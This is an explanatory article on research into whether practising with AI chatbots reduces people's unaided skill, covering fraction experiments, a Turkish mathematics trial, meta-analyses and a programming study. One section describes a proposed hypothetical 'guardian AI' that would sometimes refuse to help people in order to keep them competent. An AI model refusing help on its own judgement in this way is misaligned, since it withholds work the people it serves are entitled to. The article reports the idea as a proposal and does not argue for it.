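# Whether AI assistance builds or erodes independent human skill

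## Doing a task with AI and being able to do it alone

People usually do a task better with help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, but that does not show whether they can do it alone afterwards. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use, researchers in education, medicine and economics have studied this question among school pupils, doctors, office workers and paid volunteers. After practising with AI, some people were less able to work alone than comparable people who had practised without it, while others were no worse or somewhat better.

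Suppose a student has to add 2/3 and 1/4 and multiply the sum by 3/5, with a chatbot open beside the problem. The student types "answer?" and enters the chatbot's reply, 11/20, which is correct. A few minutes later the chatbot is gone, and the next problem is to subtract 1/2 from 3/4 and multiply the result by the sum of 2/3 and 1/4. The subtraction is easy, but to add 2/3 and 1/4 the student has to convert them to 8/12 and 3/12, a step the chatbot did last time. After looking at the problem for a while, the student skips it.

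The student is invented, but both problems come from an online experiment with paid participants in the United States, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the AI model GPT-5 each problem together with its solution, so a participant could get a finished answer by typing one word. They removed the model without warning after the twelfth problem. In transcripts from a separate study of fraction practice, published in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), some participants asked for answers directly. One wrote "answer please" and another "what is the answer". A third asked for the method, and the assistant gave the steps (find a common denominator, rewrite both fractions, add the numerators) and left the arithmetic to the participant.

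### Two scores for one person

*Assisted performance* is how well someone does a task with AI available. *Independent skill* is how well the same person does that task, or a related one, without AI. A chatbot can raise assisted performance almost regardless of what the person knows, because a copied answer is right whenever the chatbot is right. Someone with a perfect practice score may therefore have learned a great deal or nothing. Independent skill depends much more on which steps the person carried out, so it can stay the same or fall while practice scores rise.

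Asking the AI for 11/20 was *answer outsourcing*, which means having the AI produce a solution that the learner was meant to produce. This is one kind of *cognitive offloading*, the use of any outside aid to reduce the mental work a task demands. A cook who sets a timer offloads the job of remembering and loses nothing important. The fraction problem was different because its whole purpose was to make the learner do the mental work.

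Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a proposal for how doctors should work with diagnostic software, gives another reason to distrust a good assisted score. Conditions that make learning effortful can also strengthen *retention*, which is what remains after a delay, and *transfer*, which is the use of what someone has learned on unfamiliar problems. Psychologists call such a condition a *desirable difficulty* when it lowers scores during practice but improves later recall or use. The fraction test measured little of either retention or transfer. Its first problem exactly repeated a practice problem, its second recombined familiar pieces, and participants took it minutes after practice, so the experiment doesn't show what they could have done the next day.

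One student skipping a problem is weak evidence of AI's effect, since the student may have been unable to add fractions before using it. Researchers therefore compare groups. A *learning penalty* is the shortfall in independent skill of people who practised with AI, compared with similar people who did not. Someone can have a learning penalty and still improve. If a student goes from 40 to 50 marks after practising with a chatbot, and similar classmates go from 40 to 60 without one, the student has improved but has a learning penalty of ten marks.

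Some trials find that people who practice with AI do worse without it later, and others do not. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practiced with an answer-giving chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than students without AI, but 17 percent lower on a later unaided exam. In the university-style proof course studied in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), earlier access to AI raised homework scores, but the researchers detected no advantage on the exam that followed. Tsipursky also discusses a study in which customer support agents kept some of their productivity gains when their AI assistant was down.

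### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Suppose a bookkeeper and a child fail the same fraction problem. The bookkeeper added fractions by hand for years and then left them to an AI. This is *deskilling*, losing a skill through lack of use. The child has had a chatbot do every fraction exercise since the class began the topic. This is *never-skilling*, failing to acquire a skill because the AI did the work from the start. Their test papers may look identical, and only a record of what each could do earlier distinguishes the two cases. The remedies presumably differ too, since the bookkeeper may need only some practice, while the child needs someone to teach the method.

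Both terms are common in writing on medical education. According to *AI In Dental Education*, an article in *Nature Medicine* describes never-skilling as a risk during training, when AI does too much of the underlying reasoning, and deskilling as a risk for experienced clinicians after prolonged reliance. It adds a third risk, *mis-skilling*, in which people adopt flawed reasoning from incorrect AI output. For example, a student might see a chatbot add 2/3 and 1/4 by adding the tops and bottoms separately to get 3/7, and adopt that as the rule. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, point out that this kind of flawed skill looks like genuine learning. They cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than they did with no explanation, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right.

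How often any of this happens is less certain than the terms imply. In the post *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Monnerat, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, describes the *Nature Medicine* article as raising "a cautious but important concern" and says never-skilling would happen if learners failed to build the foundations. Greengrass likewise hypothesizes that the mental work a clinician keeps is linked to the clinician's later unaided ability, and proposes a way to test this.

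### Chatbots, guided tutors and effect sizes

An *unrestricted assistant* is a general chatbot that gives complete answers on request. A *guided tutor* is an AI set up to give hints, questions and feedback instead. Both may use the same underlying model, but a developer or teacher instructs the guided tutor to hold back the solution, and may also supply the correct answer and the usual mistakes for each exercise. If the student with the fraction problem typed "answer?" to a guided tutor, it might reply by asking which number both 3 and 4 divide into. In the high-school experiment, the guided tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent, far more than the unrestricted assistant did. Its users then did about as well on the exam as students who had never had AI, so they avoided the penalty but showed no measurable gain.

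Studies in this field report results on very different scales, such as marks out of 100, the share of fraction problems solved or the number of customers helped in an hour. To compare them, researchers use the *effect size*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If one class averages 70 on an exam, another averages 64 and the SD is 20, the effect size is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 SD. With an SD of 10, the same 6-point gap would be 0.6 SD, because scores would be closer together and a 6-point lead would put a student ahead of many more classmates. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.3 SD means that the average member of the stronger class scores higher than about 62 percent of the weaker class, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

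In Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment, participants who had practised with the AI solved an average of 71 percent of the three final problems, and those who had practised alone solved 77 percent. The SDs were 36 and 32 percentage points. Dividing the 6-point gap by a typical spread of 34 gives a little under 0.2. The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is −0.20, where the minus sign means that the AI group did worse. The published range of uncertainty is −0.36 to −0.03, so the data are consistent with a gap close to zero or one larger than in the classroom example above.

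The 17 percent drop in the high-school experiment is relative to the other students' exam score, so converting it into standard deviations requires knowing how widely the scores were spread. Two trials that both report a 17 percent drop may have found quite different effect sizes.

### Why independent skill matters when the AI is good

Current chatbots seldom get school fractions wrong, so it is fair to ask what people lose by leaving fractions to a chatbot. Liu and colleagues answer that schoolchildren cannot learn algebra without first learning fractions. Adults who do not plan to study algebra would need another reason to do fractions themselves.

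Unaided skill matters partly because somebody has to notice when the AI is wrong. A student who sees that 2/3 and 1/4 add up to a little under 1 can tell that the answer to the first problem must be a little under 3/5, and will question a reply of 5/4. A student without that sense of size has nothing to check the reply against. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them enough. Greengrass describes two forms of it, missing a problem because no alert appeared and abandoning a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. Tsim and colleagues cite studies in which people caught fewer AI errors as they relied on AI more, but stayed just as confident.

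However, skill alone does not make people check AI's work. Tsipursky reports an experiment with 758 knowledge workers that included one management problem chosen because it was beyond the AI's abilities. Workers with the AI were 19 percent less likely to solve it correctly than workers without it, and the result does not show that they had lost any professional knowledge. The argument that people need skill to check AI's work also becomes weaker as AI errors become rarer, and it is weakest in fields where AI outperforms anyone who could check it.

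On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which belong to three competing American companies, failed at nearly the same time. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave the times in *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). A routing error began to lock some users out of ChatGPT at about 7:43 Pacific time, and OpenAI put in a fix at about 8:17. Anthropic said the effects of the Claude outage had ended by 9:16, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. The companies gave different explanations, and public information did not confirm a common cause. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that such failures are common but rarely hit all three services at once. Many businesses keep a second AI provider in reserve, but Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, observed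 that switching does little good when several fail together.

Losing a morning to an AI outage is a nuisance for most users, but it is more serious for someone with a patient waiting or a deadline at noon. That person cannot learn the missing skill while the service is down, so they need to have it already.

The remaining reason is that someone who cannot do a task without AI is in no position to turn the AI down, whatever it costs, whoever runs it and whatever it does with their data. This holds even if the AI never makes a mistake and never goes offline. Liu and colleagues connect their results to "gradual disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis that people could lose their influence over society through many small handovers to AI. A fraction exercise of about fifteen minutes is weak evidence for a process that would take years, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the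 effects build up or fade with daily use.

### The guardian AI

Dependence is most dangerous where people need the AI to stay alive. Some writers on AI safety consider a *guardian AI*, a hypothetical superintelligent AI that is more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task and whose job is to protect humanity from catastrophe. If people rely on it for their survival and it then breaks down or develops a fault, they lose its protection when they can no longer protect themselves. Some therefore propose that a guardian should keep people competent and sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. The proposal assumes that people would learn from the AI, that they would practise while knowing it could do the work for them, and that they would learn enough to survive if it failed.

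So there are two questions. The first is how help from the AI systems people already use affects independent skill, for whom and under what conditions. The second is whether a guardian AI could in practice teach humanity to manage without it. No guardian AI exists to experiment on, so any answer to the second question has to rely on evidence about the first from trials, schools and workplaces.

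## How to test what people can do once the AI is taken away

A trial can show how practising with AI affects independent skill only if it rules out other reasons why one person might score higher than another. Suppose a college wants to know whether statistics students should have a chatbot open during their weekly exercises. Comparing the exam marks of students who use one with the marks of those who don't wouldn't settle the question. The chatbot users might be the keenest students on the course, or the ones already in trouble, and their marks would then differ even if the chatbot had no effect. A fair test needs more steps, each of which rules out a different explanation for the result.

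### The steps of a fair test

The college first gives every student a pretest without AI. If one group later scores higher, the pretest shows whether that group was ahead from the beginning. It also lets the college distinguish a student who got worse from one who improved less than the others. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a testing protocol for people who check facts with AI, and notes that a test is a form of practice. Every group therefore has to take the same tests.

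The college then draws lots to decide who practises with the chatbot and who practises without it, as the control group. Since nobody chooses a group, both should have similar proportions of keen and struggling students. The lottery also balances qualities that the pretest misses, such as patience, although small groups can still differ by chance. To preserve this balance, the college has to count all students in the group they drew, including those who never opened the chatbot. Statisticians call this an *intention-to-treat* analysis. It measures the effect of offering the chatbot, which may be smaller than the effect of using it.

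During practice, the control group should do the same exercises as the chatbot group, for about the same time, but without the chatbot. If, for example, students averaged 52 on a later test after no extra practice, 58 after practising with the chatbot and 64 after practising alone, the chatbot would have helped compared with no practice but held students back compared with ordinary practice.

Next, the college takes the chatbot away and gives everyone the same test. This prevents students from copying answers, provided they can't use another AI. An invigilator can check that in a classroom, but researchers running an online experiment usually have to rely on asking participants not to cheat. The college also has to decide whether students may use notes, calculators or web search, because someone who can solve a problem with a formula sheet may not be able to solve it without one. The questions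 also have to be new, or the test may measure how well students remember last week's answers.

A second test, a week or more later, measures what lasts. Right after practice, the method is still fresh in students' minds, and those who have just lost the chatbot may be annoyed or thrown off. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a trial with 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17. During training, the learners with AI were 1.67 SD ahead. On an unaided test straight afterwards they were 0.05 SD behind, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. A week later they were 0.41 SD ahead at modifying code, though the statistical evidence for that lead was marginal. Some people do not come back for a delayed test, and if the weaker students in one group are the ones who stay away, the groups are no longer comparable.

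Some of the questions should also look unfamiliar. If students practised finding the average of a list of exam marks, a question about average rainfall is only slightly different. They would find it much less familiar to judge which of two newspaper claims about average wages is misleading, and a student who has memorised a routine will probably get that wrong.

A student who scores 95 with the chatbot and 70 as soon as it closes may still have gained skill, since the same student might have scored 60 before ever using it. Trattner calls the difference that having the tool makes at a given moment the *tool-removal cost*, and warns that it measures neither lost skill nor psychological dependence. This difference also grows whenever the AI improves, even if the student's own ability stays the same.

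### Three experiments with GPT-5

Liu and colleagues followed much of this procedure in three experiments with a total of 1,222 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to practise with GPT-5 or without AI, then removed the AI and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

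Experiment 1 had no pretest. Of the 354 participants, 191 practised fractions with AI and 163 practised alone. On the final problems the AI group solved 57 percent and the control group 74 percent, an effect size of −0.45. Before calculating these results, the researchers removed people who had failed a simple attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to limit the study to people capable of basic fractions. These rules removed 43 of the 163 control participants but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

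People in the control group who could not add fractions were likely to fail the practice problems and so drop out of the analysis. Equally weak people in the AI group could stay in by copying three answers. The control group therefore lost about a quarter of its members, presumably mostly its weakest, while the AI group kept nearly everyone. These losses raised the control group's average for a reason unrelated to learning.

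A rough calculation shows how large this bias could be. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same share of people who would be excluded if they practised alone. That share, 26 percent, is about 50 people in the AI group. Only 6 people left that group, so about 44 of them were among the 185 who remained. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the other 141 must have solved about 75 percent to produce the group's average of 57 percent, and the gap with the control group disappears. If the 44 solved 30 percent, the others solved about 66 percent, and half of the 17-point gap remains. Nobody knows how those 44 did, so Experiment 1 cannot show how much harm the AI caused, or whether it caused any.

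Liu and colleagues pointed out this problem and designed Experiment 2 to avoid it. In that experiment, 667 people first tried three easy fraction problems without AI, and the researchers removed those who got none right or failed the attention check. AI could no longer help anyone pass this screening, and the exclusion rates were nearly equal, at 11.7 percent of the AI group and 12.9 percent of the control group. The researchers also gave the control group a side panel with worked solutions to the pretest problems and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost something from their screens.

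The gap shrank from 17 points in Experiment 1 to 6 in Experiment 2, and the effect size from −0.45 to −0.20. Fairer exclusions are the obvious explanation, but they may not be the only one. The uncertainty ranges of the two effect sizes overlap (−0.69 to −0.22 in Experiment 1, −0.36 to −0.03 in Experiment 2), and the pretest and the panel also changed what people saw before the final problems. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, those who had practised with AI solved 78 percent of the final problems and the others 85 percent, so the gap did not come only from people who struggled with fractions to begin with.

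Experiment 3 tested reading instead of fractions. The researchers gave 201 people pairs of short texts in the style of the SAT, the American college admissions test, and asked how the author of one text would respond to the other. Participants answered one pretest question, five practice questions and three final questions. The AI group got 76 percent of the final questions right and the control group 89 percent, an effect size of −0.42 with a range of −0.73 to −0.11. The design favoured the control group in one respect, because only that group had a side panel with advice on answering such questions, for example that a choice is often partly correct but contains one wrong detail.

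| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control group) | Skipped (AI group / control group) | Effect size for solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions, no pretest | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 |
| 2: fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 |
| 3: reading, with pretest | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 |

The researchers treated skipping as a measure of persistence, because wrong answers carried no penalty and anyone could have made an attempt. The AI group skipped more in all three experiments, but the difference was statistically significant only in Experiments 1 and 3. In Experiment 2, the AI group skipped 10 percent against 7 percent for the other group, a gap that could easily be chance. In the reading experiment, the researchers also counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in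 that time.

Skipped fraction problems counted as wrong, so giving up more often lowers a group's score. In both fraction experiments, the extra skipping was about half the gap in solving (9 points versus 17 in Experiment 1, and 3 versus 6 in Experiment 2). Some of the people who skipped would have got the problem wrong anyway. The rest may have been able to solve it but chosen not to try, which is a different harm from forgetting how.

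Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using AI. After watching a chatbot solve problems in seconds, people may feel that two minutes is too long to spend on one. And people who rarely work alone don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments did not test either explanation. A simpler one is that some participants may not have felt like doing arithmetic by hand, since they had just lost a convenient tool and would be paid the same whatever they did. If so, the effect might be gone by the next morning, or in an exam that counted.

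### Why asking for hints may not be what helped

At the end of Experiment 2, people in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. Sixty-one percent had mainly asked for answers, 27 percent had asked for hints or clarification, and 12 percent had not used it. Those who had asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints, 89 percent for those who had not used the AI, and 77 percent for the control group. These differences don't establish that asking for answers does harm or that asking for hints is harmless, because people chose how to use the AI.

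But the participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison isn't randomized. A careful person may ask for hints and also do well on the final problems, even if the hints made no difference. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between these groups on the pretest, and took this as a sign that their skill and motivation were similar at the start. Three one-step problems are a crude measure of both, though. Someone who can work out 3/5 + 1/4 may not be able to keep track of a three-step calculation, and easy problems hardly measure motivation.

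The 37 people who left the AI alone are the best evidence that the groups contained different kinds of people. Like the control group, they practised without AI, but they solved 89 percent of the final problems and the control group solved 77 percent. Some of that difference may be luck, since 37 is a small number. Most of it probably reflects who they were, because a person who turns down answers is likely to be good at fractions, or stubborn, or both. Without them, the people who asked for answers were probably weaker on average than the control group, which still included people of every sort. Part of the 12-point gap between those two groups would then exist even if asking for answers did no harm.

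To find out whether hints are better than answers, researchers have to randomly assign people to an AI that gives hints or one that gives answers, as they did in the high-school mathematics trial in Turkey. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not necessarily show cause and effect.

### What an average of many studies can hide

Since any one trial may be small or unusual, researchers combine trials in a *meta-analysis*, which converts their results into effect sizes and averages them, usually giving more weight to the more precise results. Most of these researchers report Hedges' *g*, the effect size used so far with a small correction for small samples. The average is meaningful only if the studies measured the same thing.

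Some studies of learning to program let students use AI in the exam. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies, with 1,069 participants, that compared the exam results of students taught with and without AI. The average effect was 0.14 (uncertainty range −0.18 to 0.47), which looks like a small benefit or none. In the seven studies where students had no AI in the exam, the average effect was −0.06 (range −0.36 to 0.24). In the three where the AI group could use it, the effect was 0.76 (range 0.24 to 1.28).

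So the 0.14 combines independent skill in most of the studies with assisted performance in the others, and its size depends on how many there are of each. If seven of the studies had allowed AI in the exam and three had forbidden it, a simple average of the same two results would have been about 0.5, even though no student had learned more. The −0.06 is the figure for independent skill, but it is far from proof that AI makes no difference. Its range includes both a penalty larger than the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment and a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Six of the ten studies also did not assign students at random.

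The largest current average for mathematics, from *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), raises a similar difficulty. *LLAMA LIMA* is a living meta-analysis, updated every two months as new studies appear. Its average effect on mathematics learning was 0.31 in the first version, from January 2026, 0.57 in the fifth, and 0.52 (range 0.32 to 0.72) in the sixth, from November 2026. The sixth version combines 74 effects from 37 studies with 6,061 participants. By the standards of education research, 0.52 is a substantial benefit.

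Strohmaier and colleagues included only studies that had a control group without generative AI and measured performance in mathematics. They did not require that students take the test without AI, and they did not include this among the thirteen study characteristics whose influence they analysed. Many of the tests may well have been ordinary written ones, but readers can't tell how much of the average effect reflects independent skill. Only 3 of the 74 effects come from delayed tests. In nine studies the AI was meant to help teachers or researchers, for example by preparing lessons, so those studies provide little evidence about pupils who use a chatbot themselves. The twelve studies that randomly assigned individual students had a lower average effect of 0.35, although the evidence that study design explains the difference is weak.

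The true effect also varies widely across studies, with a standard deviation that Strohmaier and colleagues estimate at about 0.42, so a study with an effect near 0.1 or 0.9 would be unsurprising. A school that introduced AI expecting to gain about half a standard deviation could easily gain much less.

Contractor and Reyes avoided the problem of AI in the exam by including only randomised trials that tested students without AI and had a control group with no AI. They combined 22 estimates from 13 such trials with four from their own, in which undergraduates gained from AI. The average effect was 0.18 SD in favour of AI. They excluded working professionals and general online participants, so the average does not include results like those of Liu and colleagues.

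Their average of 0.18 combines very different kinds of AI. In one of the included trials, undergraduates reviewed construction engineering with an AI assistant. Students who also had a structured guide to questioning it gained 0.86 SD, while those without the guide gained 0.09. The Turkish trial contributed −0.19 for an open chatbot and −0.01 for a guided one. Restrictions did not always help. In a trial in Berlin, students who could use an AI tutor throughout a study session gained 0.34 SD, while students who could use it only after ten minutes of reading gained 0.13, which was not statistically significant. A teacher choosing between an open chatbot and a guided tutor needs the results of trials like these, because none of the versions they tested matches the average.

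Problems in a set of studies also affect their average. Suppose AI made no difference to learning and twenty teams each ran a small trial. By chance, the AI group would come out ahead in some trials and behind in others. If journals published mostly the trials where it came out ahead, the average of the published results would show a benefit that did not exist. This is *publication bias*, and statisticians look for signs of it, such as small studies that report suspiciously large effects.

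This question was central to the objections to the best-known meta-analysis in the field. In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University in China combined 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on students' learning performance. Within a month readers had opened the paper almost 400,000 times, according to an education researcher quoted in 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026). Six days after the paper appeared, František Bartoš and two colleagues published a reanalysis of the same data, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, which received far less attention.

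On 22 April 2026 the journal's editor retracted Wang and Fan's paper because of "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", which the notice did not specify. Wang and Fan had not answered the journal's messages. 404 Media also reported that the researcher Ilkka Tuomi had noticed that some of the paper's 51 studies came from low-quality and possibly predatory journals (predatory journals charge authors a fee and publish with little or no checking). Nobody should cite the paper as evidence that ChatGPT helps students, though the retraction does not show that ChatGPT fails to help them.

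In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and co-authors examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education and found strong evidence of severe publication bias, along with extreme differences between studies. Strohmaier and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias in their mathematics studies, possibly because their criteria for including studies were stricter. They also keep correcting their list of studies. In the latest update they dropped one because they had misclassified its control group, and another because it used data from a different team's paper without acknowledging it.

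### A checklist for judging a study

The critique *ChatGPT in Education* (2025) lists three common weaknesses of studies in this field: a vague description of what students did with the AI, a poorly matched control group, and a test with no clear connection to lasting learning. The questions below cover these weaknesses and the others described above.

1. Could anyone use AI during the test? If so, the study measured assisted performance, and its result says little about independent skill.
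2. Who decided which people used AI, and how they used it? If the participants did, the groups probably differed before the study began.
3. What did the control group do in the meantime? The same exercises without AI make a much more demanding comparison than no exercises.
4. How many people did the researchers leave out of each group? Very unequal numbers are a warning, especially if the AI could have helped someone avoid exclusion.
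5. Did the AI give finished answers, or hints and questions?
6. How long after practice did the test take place, and how many people came back for it?
7. How different were the test problems from the practice problems?
8. How wide is the range of uncertainty? If it includes both a serious loss and a useful gain, the study has not settled the matter, even if the headline says "no effect".
9. If the result is an average, how many of the studies in it would pass the questions above?

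## What happens when AI gives answers on request

The high-school mathematics trial in Turkey meets most of the conditions for a fair test. It compared an unrestricted AI assistant, a guided AI tutor and practice without AI among nearly 1,000 students at one large school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and an earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives more detail.

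### A trial in fifty Turkish classes

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems, the only part that differed between the groups, and finally took an exam without books or laptops. Teachers had written a practice problem on the same idea as each exam problem, so students who understood the practice had a fair chance on the exam. Practice and exam marks both counted towards students' grades, which kept students trying but also gave them a reason to get the practice answers right however they could.

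The school places students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to a group. They left honours classes out of the main analysis because the school does not fill those at random. Control classes practised with textbooks and notes. The other classes got laptops that opened into the researchers' program, and a teacher and a technician watched for students opening anything else. Graders with no connection to the students marked the papers.

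Both AI tools ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, and had a chat window much like ChatGPT's. They differed in the *system prompt*, the developer's instructions to the model, which the user does not see. For the unrestricted assistant, which the researchers called GPT Base, the prompt contained the practice problem, an instruction to tutor the student through it, and the sentence "Please follow the student's instructions carefully." Students who asked for the answer therefore usually got it.

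The researchers wrote much longer instructions for the guided tutor, GPT Tutor. They instructed the model to ask what the student had done so far before helping, to start with as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution. Teachers supplied the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes they expected and advice on responding to them. One problem asked for the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. To reach the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, a student has to see that the original line has a slope of 2/3, that parallel lines have equal slopes, and that the given point fixes the rest of the equation. The teachers expected some students to read the slope as 2, the number in front of the x, and told the model how to correct them.

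| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unrestricted assistant | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (about the same) |

Each AI group's score is the control average plus the group's estimated difference from that average, adjusted for earlier grades, teacher, grader, grade level and session. On the exam, the unrestricted group scored 5.4 marks out of 100 below the control group. This gap is 17 percent of the control average only because that average was so low. The SD of the control group's exam scores was 27.7, so the effect size is about −0.2, nearly the same as in Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment.

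The 17 percent figure is also imprecise. It corresponds to a loss of 5.4 marks, and the usual margin of error runs from about 1 mark to nearly 10. The analysis the researchers registered before the trial, which compares the groups' averages without those adjustments, gave a loss of 3.5 marks, or about 11 percent. Other versions, such as one that included honours classes, gave losses of between 4 and 7 marks. Every version showed a statistically significant loss, so the finding of a loss is fairly secure for this school and this exam.

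The AI never ran in five class sessions. The laptops came late to one, and in two others the teacher had not realised that the class was supposed to use them. The researchers kept those classes in their assigned group, as an intention-to-treat analysis requires, and leaving them out barely changed the results.

### What the students typed

The researchers sorted the first message that each student sent about each problem. In the first session, 38 percent of these messages to the unrestricted assistant only repeated the question, and another 29 percent asked for the answer. By the fourth session, 26 percent repeated the question and 36 percent asked for the answer. Requests for help never made up more than 15 percent.

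Students with the guided tutor also began by pasting in the question, which made up 31 percent of first messages in the first session. The tutor replied with a question, and they changed their approach. By the fourth session, the most common first message was an attempted answer, such as "the answer is 456", at 24 percent, while pasted questions had dropped to 13 percent. These students sent more messages per problem and spent 13 percent more time with their tool. Because students were randomly assigned to the groups, the difference in behaviour came from the tools rather than from the kind of student using them.

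Copying was a poor strategy even for practice marks, because the assistant was often wrong. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right 51 percent of the time. It used the wrong method in 42 percent of its replies, and in 8 percent it used the right method but made arithmetic errors.

Another possible explanation for the exam loss is that students learned wrong methods from the assistant's mistakes, in which case a more accurate model would remove the harm. Bastani and colleagues checked this by using the pairing of practice and exam problems. If wrong methods had misled students, the exam loss should have been largest on problems whose practice partner the assistant usually got wrong. The assistant's wrong methods did lower practice scores, but the researchers found no sign that they carried over to the matching exam problems.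 Arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did, although a student who was reading the solution should have caught a slip more easily. The researchers concluded that students were copying answers without working through them.

This conclusion is plausible, but the analysis doesn't settle it. Arithmetic errors were associated with a somewhat larger exam loss, but the association was not statistically significant. On problems that the assistant always got right, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 marks, with a margin of error that includes zero. Unlike the assistant, the guided tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them, and the trial cannot separate the benefits of these two differences.

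Current models seldom get problems like these wrong, so a student who copied from one today would do much better on practice problems. In the Turkish study, on problems that the assistant always got right, its users scored about 36 marks higher than the control group, roughly the same gain as with the guided tutor. If Bastani and colleagues are right about the copying, a better model would widen the gap between practice marks and exam marks without teaching students any more.

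### Students did not notice

After each exam, the students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those with the unrestricted assistant gave much the same ratings as the control group, although they had scored lower. Those with the guided tutor believed they had done better than the control group, but they had not. In exchange for AI help, students in the unrestricted group were willing to give up over two minutes more exam time than control students, and those in the tutor group nearly four minutes more.

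A school could therefore not have relied on students' reports to tell whether a chatbot was helping them. Their practice marks would have been misleading too, because with either tool the gap between strong and weak students narrowed during practice but returned to normal in the exam. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the online magazine of the business school where several of the researchers work, even high-achieving students were too optimistic, while teachers tended to worry too much about AI and dismiss its advantages.

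Students took the exam within the same 90 minutes as the practice, so the trial shows what they could do with a method they had first seen an hour earlier. The trial had no delayed test, and the exam problems closely resembled the practice ones. A student who copied an answer and then studied the topic properly at home might have caught up by the following week.

### Programmers learning a new tool

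*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a larger loss among programmers than Bastani and colleagues had found among schoolchildren, even though people who write software for a living have more reason to understand what they copy. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming.

The study's 52 participants had used the programming language Python for at least a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that keep several jobs going at once. After a short warm-up exercise without AI, each participant had up to 35 minutes to write two pieces of code. One was a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run, and the other was a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everybody had instructions and web search. Half the participants, chosen at random, also had an assistant running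 OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions on request.

Then everyone took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points, on the ideas behind the two tasks. Participants had to explain concepts, read code and find faults in it. The researchers left out questions that required writing code because they did not want to penalise small syntax errors that anyone can look up.

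The AI group averaged about 50 percent on the quiz and the control group about 67 percent, an effect size of −0.74. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percent, not 17.) The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be chance. Everyone with AI completed the second task, though, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

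Screen recordings showed that some participants spent up to 11 minutes in total composing questions for the assistant, while others spent time reading and checking what it wrote. The recordings also showed that the typical control participant, working without AI, ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI participant. Some of the control group's extra errors came from misusing Trio in ways that a person can fix only by understanding how the library handles waiting. The largest gap in the quiz was on the questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin infer that people learn a library partly by hitting errors and resolving them alone, although they didn't vary the number of errors to test this.

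Unlike the Turkish students, these adults seem to have had some idea of what they had missed. The control group reported learning more, and people in the AI group wrote afterwards that they felt "lazy" or that there were "still a lot of gaps" in their understanding.

From the recordings, the researchers also sorted the AI group by how its members had used the assistant.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
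|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

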